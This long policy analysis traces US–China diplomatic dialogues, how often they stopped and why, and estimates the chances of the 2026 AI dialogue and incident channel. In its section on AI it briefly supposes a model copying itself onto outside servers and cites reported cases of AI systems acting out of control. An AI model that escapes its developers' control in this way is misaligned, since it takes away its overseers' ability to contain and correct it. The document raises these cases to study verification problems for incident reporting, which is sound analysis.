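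Those talks began in Geneva in May 2025, after American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent. Both sides cut their tariffs, and the White House said that He would continue the discussions for China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. By Beijing's count, the talks had reached their eighth round by September 2026. The negotiators have also held video calls between rounds. One on 30 July 2026 lasted more than an hour and was cordial, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026).

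This channel has produced more government acts in its first 16 months than the 2023 groups did in theirs. At a round in Malaysia in October 2025, the two sides backed away from an American threat of an extra 100 percent tariff and a Chinese plan for worldwide export controls (Fortune, 2025). The presidents then agreed in Busan on a truce that also included the soybean purchases and the fentanyl measures. Bessent said the tariff threat had given him leverage.

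Much of the work, however, undid damage that the same governments had done a few months earlier. The tariff cut from 145 percent was large compared with April 2025 levels, but it still left tariffs higher than in December 2024, when the working groups were still meeting. The channel deserves credit for stopping an escalation, but its tariff cuts should not be counted as a net gain for trade.

Even at this level, a promise can remain unsettled for months, as happened with rare earths. Manufacturers need these metals for magnets, motors and electronics, and China dominates their supply. In November 2025, the White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed export controls on them. Six months later, the White House announced that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of several of these metals. This wording was weaker, and the first promise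 should already have solved the problem. In July 2026, Bessent was still telling He that Washington expected Beijing "to fully meet its commitments on rare earths", according to TTNews (2026).

The earlier groups could discuss export controls but had nothing to offer in return for changing them. Bessent and He could bargain over the controls because their presidents had made them part of the same negotiation as tariffs. The drawback is that almost every economic dispute now goes through three busy people, and small problems may have to wait for the next summit.

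### The Board of Trade

The Board of Trade is supposed to relieve this pressure. Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) suggested that the board could be one of the two biggest results of the May 2026 summit, because it might let officials settle problems without making every round of talks a summit. The White House called the Board of Trade and the accompanying Board of Investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement.

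In late July, a Chinese official said that the two teams were still discussing the board of trade's structure, functions and operating model, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026). The board held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November, six months after the summit.

By then the board's first task was largely complete. In September, He, Bessent and Greer had agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side, most of them to the standard rates each country charges other trading partners. Chan and Leung counted 1,619 American items on the lists, including farm goods and medical equipment, and 77 categories of Chinese goods, such as fireworks, tableware and soccer balls (*US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts*, 2026). The lists leave out chips, electric vehicles and batteries.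 By comparison, the United States imported about $440 billion of Chinese goods in 2024.

The trade economist Simon Evenett doubted in May that the board was necessary. In *The Missing Deliverable* (Evenett 2026), he described it as mainly a vehicle for gradually unwinding the tariffs of 2025, and called its scale modest. The two governments have since supported his view by showing that they can negotiate such cuts without the board. It may prove more useful for carrying them out, since the product lists will need adjusting and the two sides disagree about farm purchases. They have already set up an agricultural working group under the board to discuss market access and regulation. If the group can settle disputes over plant inspections or disease rules, it will be doing what the Joint Commission did best.

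On 19 November, six days after the board's first formal meeting, Trump told Xi that the board had brought greater balance to the relationship, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says U.S.-China Board of Trade Has Brought Greater Balance* (2026).

### What a readout can prove

Most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from readouts, the short summaries that each government issues after a meeting. A readout is good evidence that officials met, and of who led each side and which subjects they raised, but much weaker evidence of how the other side responded. After the economic group's February 2024 round, China's finance ministry listed its concerns about American tariffs, sanctions and investment limits, while the Treasury listed its concerns about Chinese industrial policy, according to South China Morning Post's *Senior Chinese officials voice concerns on US tariffs, investment curbs*.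 Both accounts were probably accurate, but neither shows whether either side made concessions.

Stock phrases make the problem worse, because they describe meetings with different results in the same words. Xinhua, the state news agency, called the July 2026 call "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). It used the same three adjectives for the New York talks in September, the call of 6 November and the Board of Trade's first meeting. The September talks led to published tariff lists within days. On the November call, however, the two sides mainly pressed each other over earlier pledges and new trade measures, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Keep Official Trade Channel Open Amid Disputes* (2026).

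Some statements deserve more weight because they are awkward for the government making them. The curt American text of July 2017 is believable because ministers who host a meeting usually want to call it a success. Similarly, ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that Bessent said China was falling short on its broader farm purchases, although he spoke on the eve of Xi's visit in September 2026 and had good reason to present the talks as going well.

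Both governments published the tariff lists, so each can hold the other to them, but only Washington announced a figure for the wider farm purchases. Gabriel Wildau, an analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, called such differences "minor inconsistencies", according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). He thought Beijing just wanted to be seen buying out of genuine need. That reading was reasonable in May, but the difference looks more serious now that purchases are running far behind the American figure.

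The verbs in official accounts are also a rough guide to what a meeting delivered. In the Treasury's account of the Shanghai round, officials "discussed" capital markets and the ownership of companies, which may have changed nothing. They also "exchanged" letters and contact points, which a congressional committee or an auditor could later ask to see. The same test works for the tariff cuts. China Daily's *China, US agree to cut tariffs on $30b of goods* (2026) reports that the two sides will make the cuts simultaneously after finishing their domestic procedures, so the evidence to look for is a dated customs notice.

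The new agricultural group has released even less information. It met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, keeping a promise to meet before the end of the year. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first agricultural working group meeting under Board of Trade* (2026) covers the meeting in one sentence, which does not mention what the officials discussed.

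## How often the dialogues stopped, and why

The dialogues covered so far have stopped 21 times, first in 1995. It is usually easy to tell whether another meeting followed, even when a readout doesn't show what the previous one achieved.

In the table below, a stop means that one government announced a halt to talks or that a standing body stopped meeting. A single missed round, such as the human rights round that the two governments skipped in 2014, does not count. Bodies that began and stopped together share a row, so the four parts of the 2017 framework count once, as do the three economic groups of 2023 and the various defence talks.

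The years column gives the length of each period of operation, rounded to the nearest year, with a minimum of one. Dates for the military and human rights talks come partly from the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *IV. Military Exchanges Between China and the U.S* (2000), and Liu's 2015 Chinese survey, *中美已创设90多个对话机制 涉及全方位各个领域*.

| Dialogue | Began or restarted | Stopped | Ended by | Trigger | Years | Talks resumed |
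|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 1983 | 2016 | US | New administration | 33 | July 2017, new body |
| Strategic Economic Dialogue and its successor | Dec 2006 | June 2016 | US | New administration | 10 | June 2017, new body (12 months) |
| Comprehensive Dialogue | June 2017 | Nov 2018 | Mostly US | Trade dispute | 1 | Oct 2023, new groups (59 months) |
| 2023 economic groups | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 | US | New administration | 1 | May 2025, new body (5 months) |
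| Economic track | May 2025 | No stop | | | 2 | |
| Political track | Oct 2025 | No stop | | | 1 | |
| Cyber working group | July 2013 | May 2014 | China | US hacking indictments | 1 | Dec 2015, new body (18 months) |
| Cybercrime dialogue | Dec 2015 | Dec 2016 | US | New administration | 1 | Oct 2017, new body (10 months) |
| Climate talks | 2013 | 2016 | US | New administration | 3 | 2021, new body (about 5 years) |
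| | 2021 | Aug 2022 | China | Pelosi's Taiwan visit | 1 | By Nov 2023 (15 months at most) |
| | Nov 2023 | Sept 2024 | US | New administration | 1 | Not resumed |
| Drug cooperation | 2002 | Aug 2022 | China | Pelosi's Taiwan visit | 20 | Jan 2024 (17 months) |
| | Jan 2024 | No stop | | | 3 | |
| Human rights dialogue | Dec 1990 | Jan 1995 | China | Unclear | 4 | Jan 1999 (4 years) |
| | Jan 1999 | May 1999 | China | Embassy bombing | 1 | By Dec 2002 (43 months at most) |
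| | By Dec 2002 | Dec 2002 | US, then China | US thought it ineffective | 1 | May 2008 (65 months) |
| | May 2008 | After May 2008 | Probably China | Arms sales to Taiwan | 1 | May 2010 (2 years) |
| | May 2010 | Aug 2015 | Disputed | Dalai Lama meeting, or US loss of interest | 5 | Not resumed |
| Defence talks | Dec 1997 | May 1999 | China | Embassy bombing | 1 | Jan 2000 (8 months) |
| | Jan 2000 | April 2001 | US | Aircraft collision | 1 | Dec 2002 (20 months) |
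| | Dec 2002 | Oct 2007 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | 5 | Feb 2008 (4 months) |
| | Feb 2008 | Oct 2008 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | 1 | 2009 (14 months at most) |
| | 2009 | Jan 2010 | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | 1 | Oct 2010 (9 months) |
| | Oct 2010 | Aug 2022 | China | Pelosi's Taiwan visit | 12 | Jan 2024 (17 months) |
| | Jan 2024 | No stop | | | 3 | |

The sources disagree about when some military dialogues stopped and who stopped them. Liu writes that the embassy bombing of 1999 halted the Defense Consultative Talks until December 2002, but the Chinese foreign ministry records two rounds in 2000. The later gap followed the aircraft collision of April 2001. Carnegie Endowment (2021) lists that halt as a Chinese suspension, while the Congressional Research Service describes it as an American decision. After the White House objected to a full suspension, Defense Secretary Donald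 Rumsfeld restricted contacts and approved them case by case.

Some halts were also only partial. According to the Congressional Research Service, an American aircraft carrier visited Hong Kong in February 2010, and the US Pacific commander met a senior Chinese general in Beijing that May. The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018) nonetheless says that China cut off all military contact for nearly a year in 2010.

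### China's eight measures of August 2022

On 5 August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, China halted talks in more fields at once than on any other occasion in the table. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), lists eight measures in response to the visit.

China cancelled three sets of military meetings: talks between regional commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the maritime safety talks. It suspended cooperation on the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. It left economic talks off the list. China set no end date for the measures and named nothing that Washington could do to have them lifted.

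Governments cancel meetings and suspend continuing work, such as police inquiries. The two sides have to arrange a new meeting to replace a cancelled one, whereas officials can resume suspended work when their leaders allow it. On paper, "cancelled" therefore sounds more final.

The wording did not predict how long each halt lasted. Military talks and drug cooperation both resumed in January 2024. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) counts 16 months in which senior military communication was effectively frozen. The ministry also uses such verbs inconsistently in its English texts. It wrote in one account that China decided in May 1999 to "suspend" high-level military exchanges, and in another that it decided to "postpone" them.

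Beijing said the 2022 measures were justified and not excessive. In *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*, Wang describes this as a reply to American suggestions that China had overreacted. But the measures hurt people who had no part in the dispute, since drug and climate cooperation had nothing to do with Taiwan.

China had done something similar in 1999, two days after the American-led NATO bombing of its Belgrade embassy killed three Chinese journalists. It halted military exchanges, arms control consultations and the human rights dialogue in one announcement, according to *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That time it made specific demands, including a public apology and an investigation. President Clinton apologised, and on 16 December the United States agreed to pay $28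 million for damage to the embassy. Defence talks resumed less than six weeks later, so the settlement probably helped.

### What caused the stops

| Cause | Stops | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute on another subject | 9 | Defence talks in 1999, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2022; human rights in 1999 and 2008; climate and drugs in 2022 |
| New US administration | 6 | Four bodies after 2016, two after 2024 |
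| Dispute on the same subject | 3 | Defence talks in 2001, cyber group in 2014, Comprehensive Dialogue in 2018 |
| Loss of purpose | 2 | Human rights in 2002 and 2015 |
| Unclear | 1 | Human rights in 1995 |

Disputes over Taiwan caused seven of the nine stops in the first row. That row includes the defence talks that stopped in 1999, 2007, 2008 and 2010, because they dealt mainly with safety and military exchanges, and nothing officers could have agreed there would have stopped an arms sale. This choice is debatable, since arms sales and a bombing are military matters. If those four stops were counted as disputes on the same subject, that group would rise to seven and disputes elsewhere would fall to five.

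The two governments have stopped talks about equally often. China ended 11, and the United States ended nine if we count lapses under a new president as American. The two sides' roles in the last human rights case are disputed. China usually announced its halts, while American administrations more often stopped holding meetings.

New presidents sometimes keep the talks they inherit. Obama enlarged Bush's economic dialogue, and in 2025 the second Trump administration kept both the drug working group and the defence talks. Drugs were among Trump's priorities, which probably helped the working group survive. But a president may have little interest in a forum his own party created. Biden's Treasury had no plans to revive the Obama-era dialogue, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the South China Morning Post.

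Loss of purpose is harder to date because it happens gradually. Kamm describes one visible sign, the falling rank of the Chinese officials who led human rights talks with foreign governments. Vice ministers led the talks at first, then assistant ministers, then directors general, and finally deputy directors general or special representatives.

A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, helps to explain why China halts talks over unrelated disputes. It found that Chinese military leaders treated the relationship as "a vehicle to pursue strategic political ends". If contact is a political favour, withdrawing it is an obvious way to protest. Seven of the nine halts over unrelated disputes came after the study, so the later record supports it fairly well.

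The study also suggests a problem for Washington. Some Americans have argued that the more US officials value the contacts, the more leverage China gains by withholding them. In 2011 a US defence official, Michael Schiffer, said that contacts should be neither a reward nor a punishment. China has since withheld contacts on climate and drugs as well. It has done the same to other countries, for example halting human rights talks with Norway after the jailed dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010.

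### The yearly rate

The yearly rate of stopping is the number of stops divided by the years in which the dialogues were running:

21 stops ÷ 114 years = 0.18, or about 18 percent a year

This is equivalent to one stop for every five or six years that a dialogue runs. The rate differs greatly by field.

| Field | Years running | Stops | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, economic and general political talks | 48 | 4 | 8% |
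| Defence | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Drugs | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Human rights | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Climate | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Cyber | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Total | 114 | 21 | 18% |

The share of dialogues that stopped early is a more useful guide for a new one. Leaving out restarts, ten of the dialogues in the table began at least two years ago. Five of them stopped within two years of starting: the defence talks, the cyber working group, the cybercrime dialogue, the Comprehensive Dialogue and the economic groups of 2023.

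5 ÷ 10 = 50 percent stopped within two years

The five-year calculation has to leave out the groups that began in 2023. They have already stopped, but a dialogue that began that year and is still running could not yet count as having lasted five years, so including the 2023 groups would bias the result. Six of the other nine dialogues stopped within five years. The climate and human rights talks stopped between their second and fifth years, and the other four stopped earlier.

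6 ÷ 9 = 67 percent stopped within five years

If the risk of stopping were a constant 18 percent a year, only about a third of dialogues would stop in their first two years. Half actually did, which suggests that the risk is higher in the early years. Dialogues may last beyond that because the participants found useful work to do, or because the subjects were easier from the start.

### Why the uncertainty is wider than it looks

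Even if every stop were independent of the others, 21 stops in 114 years would fit a true yearly rate from 11 to 28 percent (95 percent range). The early figures are much less certain, since five stops out of ten would fit a true share from 19 to 81 percent.

The stops were not independent, however. Five events account for 13 of them: the changes of president in 2017 and 2025, the embassy bombing, Pelosi's visit and, probably, the Taiwan arms sale of October 2008. The stops came from 13 separate events in all, and counting each event as one independent case widens the range to roughly 10 to 32 percent. That range still assumes that future events will halt about as many talks as past ones did, and a war over Taiwan could halt nearly all of them.

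The overall rate also depends heavily on the Joint Commission, which accounts for 33 of the 114 years but only one stop. Without it, the rate rises to 20 stops in 81 years, or 25 percent. Drug cooperation from 2002 to 2022 accounts for another 20 years and one stop, but it was more a channel for exchanging intelligence than a forum with regular rounds. Leaving out both gives 19 stops in 61 years, or 31 percent.

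Even the Joint Commission must have skipped several years, because Liu counted only 25 rounds by September 2015, in its 33rd year. If either government halted it during one of those gaps, the table is missing at least one stop.

The choice of dialogues could bias the rate in either direction. The table omits most of the 90 or so dialogues, including the Joint Economic Committee, which, according to Liu, began in 1980 and had held 17 ministerial meetings by 2009. Adding more long-lived bodies like this would lower the rate. But the table also omits some dialogues that failed, such as the arms control consultations that China suspended in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan (CGTN, *China suspends arms control and non-proliferation consultations with U.S*, 2024).

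### Pauses and permanent ends

The two governments returned to the subject after most stops. They resumed the same talks or cooperation after 12 of the 21 stops and set up a successor after seven. In at least 14 cases, officials were talking about the subject again within two years.

Talks resumed after all nine halts over another subject, and the median gap was no more than 15 months, so a Chinese suspension has usually been temporary. None of the six bodies that lapsed under a new US administration returned in its old form, but new bodies replaced five of them, after gaps ranging from five months to about five years.

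Replacing a dialogue can preserve earlier agreements. When the 2017 dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity replaced the cybercrime dialogue, both governments said the results of the earlier dialogue's three rounds "remain valid", according to Federal Times' *Trump admin, China reaffirm commitment to 2015 cyber agreement* (2017). But the new dialogue met only once.

Talks that resume can also be weaker than before. When the human rights dialogue returned in 2010, campaign groups no longer took part in its seminars. Corinna-Barbara Francis of Amnesty International told DW that this was "a very big step backwards", because those groups knew China's record.

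It can be hard to tell at the time whether a dialogue has paused or ended. In October 2018 China withdrew from that month's round of the diplomatic and security dialogue after the United States sanctioned a Chinese military department that had bought Russian weapons. The Diplomat consigned the dialogue to "the dustbin of U.S.-China relations", but it met again the following month and then lapsed without an announcement.

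The human rights dialogue, which stopped in 2015, and the climate working group, which stopped in 2024, are the only two that have neither resumed nor been replaced. The climate gap is still shorter than the one that began in 2016, which ended only after another change of president.

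## What the record predicts for a standing AI risk channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, then let the dialogue lapse without a second round. The dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in September 2026 are their second attempt.

### The Geneva meeting of 2024

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Geneva talks as mostly "setting up the table". They ended without a joint statement, a project or any new rules, though both governments called them constructive.

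The two delegations came for different purposes. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included AI safety specialists who wanted to manage particular risks. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, with support from the technology ministries. Beijing seems to have valued the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship. Each side also raised a complaint that the other delegation could not settle. The Americans objected to Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American controls on AI chips.

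That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, credits the Geneva meeting with producing this agreement. The meeting did come first, by six months, but that is weak evidence that it led to the agreement. Neither government offered a way to verify the agreement, so it is only a statement.

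### What the governments agreed in 2026

In May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. Trump was more doubtful and told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

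Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials discussed AI during the September trade consultations in New York. A few days later, the two governments published short texts on the new dialogue and channel. The table below compares the wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

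| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | "Established" | Agreed to establish |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed to establish, for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish, for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text kept "AI".

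Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), says the two sides had not settled who would decide what counts as a serious threat, and that China had not clearly committed to operating its side of the channel.

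Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary says the November round needed to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

### Did the November round take place?

The two presidents discussed AI in November, but there is no clear evidence of a separate round of the AI dialogue. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before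 release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not promise to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said both presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions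 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

On 24 November Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, praised the dialogue as a good first step but did not mention any round taking place. Neither government seems to have published an account of one by early December. Washington could argue that the presidents' conversation was the promised exchange, and that would arguably satisfy its text, which required only an exchange by November. But the presidents also had trade and Iran to discuss, so they are unlikely to have written rules for reporting incidents.

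### How far earlier dialogues got

The table below gives the highest level each earlier dialogue reached on the four-level scale. A dialogue gets credit for a government act if officials agreed to the act there or other evidence links it to the talks, even if the government might have acted anyway. The table leaves out the 2025 political track because little is known about its results.

| Dialogue | Example of its best results | Highest level |
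|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | Simpler recall rules for medical devices | Government act |
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue and its predecessor | New rules on derivatives | Government act |
| Comprehensive Dialogue, 2017 | China reopened its beef market | Government act |
| Economic groups, 2023 | Contact lists for financial stress | Contact |
| Economic track, 2025 | Tariff cuts | Government act |
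| Cyber working group, 2013 | Talks between officials | Contact |
| Cybercrime dialogue, 2015 | Guidelines for requesting help | Government act |
| Climate talks | Emissions targets, methane plans | Government act |
| Drug cooperation | Controls on fentanyl precursors | Government act |
| Human rights dialogue | Information on named prisoners | Contact |
| Defence talks | Rules for encounters at sea and in the air | Government act |
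| AI talks, 2024 | One meeting | Contact |

8 ÷ 12 = 67 percent reached a checkable government act

0 ÷ 12 = 0 percent are known to have changed the problem

Some of these ratings are debatable. The cybercrime guidelines and the encounter rules are agreements about procedure, and counting them as contact would lower the first share to 50 percent. Crediting the human rights dialogue with some reduced prison sentences would instead raise that share to 75 percent.

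The count of zero may be too low, because something measurable did improve in three of the 12 cases. Overdose deaths fell in the United States, renewable energy grew in China, and Chinese households consumed more. The talks may have contributed to some of this, but nobody has shown how much. On the present evidence, supporters can claim at most 3 of the 12 cases, or 25 percent.

### Which past cases to compare

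The estimate for a new dialogue depends heavily on which past dialogues it is compared with. The single-subject groups in the table below cover drugs, cybercrime, hacking, climate, human rights, defence and AI. For drugs and cybercrime, Washington had offered a concession or made a threat.

| Reference class | Test | Record | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier dialogues | Ever produced a government act | 8 of 12 (67%) | 35–90% |
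| New bodies since 2013 | Produced one within two years | 4 of 7 (57%) | 18–90% |
| Single-subject groups, with a concession or threat | Ever produced one | 2 of 2 (100%) | 16–100% |
| Single-subject groups, mostly without either | Ever produced one | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5–85% |
| Urgent American calls to China | Prompt contact | 2 of 7 (29%) | 4–71% |

The ranges overlap too much to prove that one class does better than another. But the difference between groups with and without a concession fits the history of the human rights and drug talks.

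The AI dialogue and the incident channel belong in different categories. The dialogue is a forum where officials compare risks and testing methods, so it most resembles a new single-subject group. So far it has no visible concession attached. The channel is a warning line, so it succeeds if somebody answers in an emergency, even if it never leads to a new rule.

### An estimate for the dialogue

A reasonable starting estimate is that the AI dialogue has about a 50 percent chance of producing a checkable government act by September 2028, two years after the agreement, though anything from 20 to 80 percent would be defensible. Such an act could be a published definition of a reportable incident, or a regulation that requires developers to report one. An estimate based on the new bodies since 2013 would be 57 percent, and one based on the single-subject groups without a concession would be 40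 percent.

The dialogue could also stop before then. Half of the ten dialogues examined earlier stopped within two years. Adding the AI talks of 2024, which met once, makes it six of 11, or 55 percent. But three of those six lapsed around a change of US president, and the next president takes office in January 2029, after the two years are over. Leaving those three out gives a lower figure:

3 ÷ 8 = 38 percent stopped within two years for other reasons (95 percent range: 9 to 76 percent)

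The overall stopping rate of 18 percent a year implies a similar chance of stopping, about 33 percent over two years. The dialogue therefore has a roughly 62 percent chance of still running in September 2028.

If the two questions were independent, the chance of both a government act and a surviving dialogue would be:

0.50 × 0.62 = 0.31, or about 30 percent

Multiplying the two low ends (20 and 24 percent) gives 5 percent, and multiplying the two high ends (80 and 91 percent) gives 73 percent. Both extremes are unlikely, because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. The two questions are probably not independent, because a dialogue that produces results gives both governments a reason to keep it. However, the two governments agreed on the cybercrime dialogue's guidelines at its first round, and it still lapsed a year later.

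The record of 12 dialogues contains no successes from which to estimate the chance of a measured change in AI risk. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a small sample never gives a probability of zero. Under this rule, the chance is 1 in 14, or about 7 percent. That may be too high for a two-year period, since several of the dialogues ran for a decade or more.

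### An estimate for the incident channel

The governments will probably open the AI risk line. They opened all four earlier lines for which there are good records: the leaders' hotline, the defence link, the satellite email link and the cybercrime hotline. Based on that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 83 percent chance that they will open this one. It may take a while, as the cybercrime hotline took more than 14 months.

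Whether anyone answers will depend on the kind of incident. When China had a grievance against the United States, none of five American attempts brought a prompt answer, which becomes 14 percent under the same rule. When it had none, both calls went through, which becomes 75 percent. If half of serious AI incidents come with no grievance, the chance that the channel both exists and works in its first real test is:

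0.83 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.37, or about 37 percent

The estimate falls to about 25 percent if only a quarter of incidents are free of blame, and rises to about 50 percent if three-quarters are. These figures may be too low, because the public record of hotlines probably overrepresents failures. They also cover only calls to Beijing. A Chinese warning could go unanswered too, as China says its emails about Starlink did.

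The channel's design could matter more than any of these numbers. It would resemble the satellite link if it connected technicians who had a form to fill in and permission to send it, and the military telephone if each message needed a minister's approval.

### Where AI differs from the earlier subjects

Promises about AI may be harder to check than any since the 2015 promise on hacking. If a laboratory finds that its model has copied itself onto outside servers and its government sends no warning, the other government may never learn that it had grounds for complaint. American officials might not even know about such an incident at an American laboratory, since in May Bessent described the leading AI companies' cooperation with the government as entirely voluntary. This is a good reason to lower the 50 percent estimate for a checkable act, perhaps to 40 percent.

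The threshold for an alert will be hard to set. According to 虎嗅网, the British group CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026. If each case triggered an alert, the channel would carry about ten messages a day, and officials would soon stop reading them. But if the two sides reserve the channel for national security threats, each government will have to admit that it created such a threat before it can send a warning.

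AI also changes between rounds of talks. Trade officials could work on pirated software for nine years because the problem stayed much the same. In May, Bessent expected the next models from OpenAI and Google to bring large jumps in ability within months. A rule that names particular models or abilities could go out of date as quickly as China's early lists of fentanyl chemicals did. As with fentanyl, the remedy might be to define a broad class of dangerous behaviour instead of listing examples.

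A dispute over chip controls is the most obvious thing that could stop the talks. China raised the controls in Geneva in 2024, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer kept them off the agenda in September 2026. So far China has not retaliated by disrupting the dialogue. On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's, but China still came to the New York talks later that month. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and Xi met Trump three days later. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement between Washington and nine other countries. The spokesperson criticised closed blocs but said China and the US were still in touch about the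 summit, according to China News Service (2026).

In 2014 a single set of indictments ended the cyber working group, so this is a real change, but it may not last. China also wanted tariff cuts and a longer trade truce this autumn, and the current truce expires in January. Officials first held the AI talks alongside the trade talks, so a collapse of the truce could end the AI dialogue too. Judging by the earlier halts, Taiwan is probably a greater danger to the dialogue than chips.

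Fear of a shared accident is the best reason to expect more from the AI channel than from most earlier talks. In spring 2026, according to a CNN report retold by 虎嗅网, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had gathered to board the ship before a senior analyst realized the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was unaware of the incident.

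If the report is accurate, an AI error nearly caused American troops to board a Chinese ship by force. But a channel for reporting known incidents would not have helped, because the Americans did not yet know about the error. They would have needed to ask Beijing about the cargo and believe the answer. The channel would be more useful in such cases if either side could also use it to ask questions.

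Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A quick message from the country whose AI malfunctioned would help even if the other side only half believed it. Both governments also have reason to keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals, a shared aim that the human rights dialogue never had.

### The best case for each side

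The dialogues that succeeded also support a sceptical view of an AI channel. In most of those that led to government action, either the two governments had something to trade or China already wanted the changes requested. The AI dialogue has no visible bargain, and Washington has ruled out some of the possible results. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the day he met Xi, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation to hold the technology back. China, however, wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. If neither government will regulate its developers at the other's request, the talks may produce little beyond meetings and statements of principle.

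The sceptics also have modest expectations for the wider US–China relationship. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicts that future engagement will limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. Abiri supports the dialogue but objects that incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices touches on this, but it would not oblige any company to use them.

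Supporters can reply that a warning line is meant to limit risks. Contact between officials, the lowest useful level of result, would be enough for the channel to succeed. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposes technical exchanges, practice exercises, shared terms and a way to communicate about incidents. Her proposals resemble the crisis exercise and contact lists that the 2023 financial group delivered without any bargain.

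Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on incident reports and testing methods if they are reciprocal, but says China would not accept rules that the United States defines alone. Washington could probably meet that condition. Reciprocity would also protect American interests, since each side would have to disclose the same kinds of incident.

The record supports the sceptics' doubts that the dialogue would change what AI developers do, but supporters have the better argument on the channel, mainly because it would cost so little. A 37 percent chance of a prompt answer is poor for an emergency line, but it is better than having to find a contact after an accident. If an AI line would take anything like the ten years the satellite link took to become useful, the two governments have good reason to start sending test messages now.
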